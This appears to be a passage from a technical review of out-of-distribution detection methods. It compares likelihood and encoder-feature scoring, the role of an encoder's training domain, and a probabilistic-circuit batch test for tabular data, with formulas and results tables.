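A short calculation suggests why the noise is enough. Once the image is removed, the only information left about it is the strength of the noise, $\sigma = (1-\lambda)\alpha$. A colour image has 3,072 values, so $\sigma$ can be estimated from the noise to within about 1.3%. If the flow's likelihood falls steadily as the noise gets stronger, ranking images by likelihood is almost the same as ranking them by $\lambda$, and the flow only puts the encoder's similarity on a different scale.

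Kim and Yoon draw a conclusion about likelihood from this result, namely that it depends mainly on entropy and not on what an image shows. Doubling the standard deviation of pure noise adds $3072 \ln 2$, or about 2,130 nats, to its entropy. If an image is present, its own variation makes the difference smaller, which helps to explain why the noise-only version can do better. Their theorem gives a sufficient condition for the entropy part of the likelihood gap to be larger without the image. If $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the noise strengths for familiar and unfamiliar images, and $\Sigma_Q$ is the covariance of the unfamiliar images, the condition is

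$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_P^2} > \frac{2\pi e\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_Q)}{d\,\exp(2\mathbb{H}(P)/d)}.$$

Kim and Yoon's conclusion about likelihood is compatible with the simpler reading that the encoder does nearly all the detecting. They do not claim that SPEM beats the similarity on its own.

The flow helps a little in some cases. On MNIST-C, a collection of digits with 15 kinds of corruption, SPEM raised AUROC from 0.983 to 0.992 for changes in brightness but lowered it from 0.788 to 0.768 for resized digits. Both methods reached only about 0.62 on rotated digits, evidently because rotation changes the features too little.

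The choice of encoder matters more. On Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, SPEM scored 0.964 with ResNet-50, 0.862 with ResNet-101 and 0.921 with ResNet-152, so a larger network was not reliably better. How the features are processed also matters. Kim and Yoon cap feature values at the 90th percentile of those in the training data, and without this step AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN fell from 0.936 to 0.847.

### The encoder's own training data

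The image repairs rely on explicit assumptions about backgrounds, compressors or neighbouring pixels. An encoder relies instead on what it learned from its training data. This works well for everyday photographs, because encoders trained on millions of pictures already exist and no one has to decide which part of an image is background. Barkley and colleagues found that even a simple distance between these encoders' features can outperform the best pixel-based diffusion detectors.

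Scoring learned features works less well when the encoder's training data do not match the task. Ding and colleagues tested this on microscope images of tissue from the PatchCamelyon dataset. They trained the diffusion model on healthy tissue and treated images with tumours as OOD. None of the three encoders was trained with category labels.

| Encoder | Encoder's training data | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
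|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | everyday photographs | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| Pathology-SSL | tissue images | 0.815 | 0.853 |
| Uni | tissue images | 0.894 | 0.884 |

An encoder for photographs was close to useless for this task, even though both datasets consist of images with smooth local structure. The same diffusion model settings worked with every encoder. Domain-specific knowledge is now concentrated in the encoder, which is convenient where a good one exists.

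Astronomy has a large pretrained model, AION-1. *Learning What's Real* (2026) fits a spline flow to embeddings of about 80,000 galaxy images, then selects the galaxies with the lowest likelihoods, out of about 100,000, as candidate outliers. One set of embeddings comes from AION-1, and two others come from the paper's own encoder, which separates features of the galaxy from features of the instrument. A flow fitted to the galaxy features should find strange galaxies, while one fitted to the instrument features should find strange measurements. The choice of embedding therefore affects what counts as unusual. The experiment produces a ranking for astronomers to inspect, but no AUROC to show how many of the outliers are real.

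Many other fields have no comparable encoder. Gungor and colleagues noted the lack of large pretrained models for time series. Hospital records present a more basic difficulty, since two hospitals may not record the same columns. One can train an encoder on the in-distribution data, as OpenOOD does, but this usually requires category labels, and the features may then keep only the information that distinguishes the known categories. On the bacteria benchmark, detection with a classifier's features also became much worse as training continued, and a user without OOD examples could not have noticed the decline.

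### Using every node of a probabilistic circuit

A generative model can also supply the features itself, without a separately trained encoder. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published in August 2026, takes its features from probabilistic circuits. A circuit is a network of three kinds of nodes. Input nodes hold the distribution of a single column, product nodes multiply the probabilities of separate groups of columns, and sum nodes take weighted averages of alternative distributions over the same columns. The final node, the root, gives the probability of the whole row.

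An ordinary likelihood detector uses only the root. The new method records the probabilities at many nodes, which form a vector $L(x)$, and averages this vector over a batch of $T$ inputs. The test statistic is the distance between that average and the average $\mu_P$ that the circuit itself predicts:

$$\Delta_T = \left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(x_t) - \mu_P\right\|.$$

An invented example with two yes-or-no columns shows a shift that is detectable from the input nodes but not from the root. In the training data, the columns are independent and each is "yes" 90% of the time. In the OOD data, 81% of rows are "yes, yes", 18% are "yes, no" and 1% are "no, no". The root gives "yes, no" and "no, yes" the same probability of 0.09, so its values have the same distribution in both datasets, and no test based on the root likelihood can separate them, however large the batch. A test based on the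 input nodes can, because their average probabilities change from 0.82 in both columns to 0.892 in the first and 0.748 in the second.

The circuit's structure also allows an exact calculation of $\mu_P$ and of the covariance $\Sigma_P$ of the node vector. For a batch of familiar inputs, the expected value of $\Delta_T^2$ is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_P)/T$. An approximate threshold for a false-alarm rate $\delta$ is then

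$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_P)}{T} + \frac{z_{1-\delta}}{T}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_P^2)}},$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is about 1.64 for $\delta = 0.05$. Setting the threshold therefore requires no held-out data, unlike the fifth-percentile rule.

The tests used five tabular datasets, including census records and sensor readings from electric motors. In each test, one class was in-distribution and another was OOD. The table shows the average share of OOD batches that each method flagged at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The kernel test compares the OOD batch with samples drawn from the circuit.

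| Batch size | Node vector | Root likelihood | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.716 | 0.276 | 0.681 |
| 50 | 0.932 | 0.461 | 0.892 |
| 100 | 0.987 | 0.542 | 0.979 |

With a single row, the node vector flags fewer OOD inputs than the 5% that random flagging would catch. It is therefore useful for detecting a change in a stream of records, but not for judging one patient or payment. With ten rows, it flags far more OOD batches than the root likelihood does, though the exact figure is uncertain. In the paper's comparison of node types, input and sum nodes, the combination chosen for the main tests, flagged only 36.9% of batches of ten and 91.8% of batches of 100.

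Larger batches also expose errors in the circuit. With 1,000 familiar rows per batch, the method raised false alarms on 17.8% of batches, compared with 44.6% for the root likelihood and 80.7% for the kernel test. On full-size MNIST images, where the circuit fits less well, the method's false-alarm rate reached 82.3%. The threshold is correct for data drawn from the circuit, but real data differ from it in small ways that a large enough batch will reveal.

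The method needs no encoder, background or neighbouring pixels, but its theory covers only discrete columns, so continuous measurements must first be sorted into categories. It can indicate which columns have changed, since each node belongs to a known group of columns. For single inputs, the paper points to a related method, Membership Circuits, which tests an input at every node and combines the results into one value at the root.
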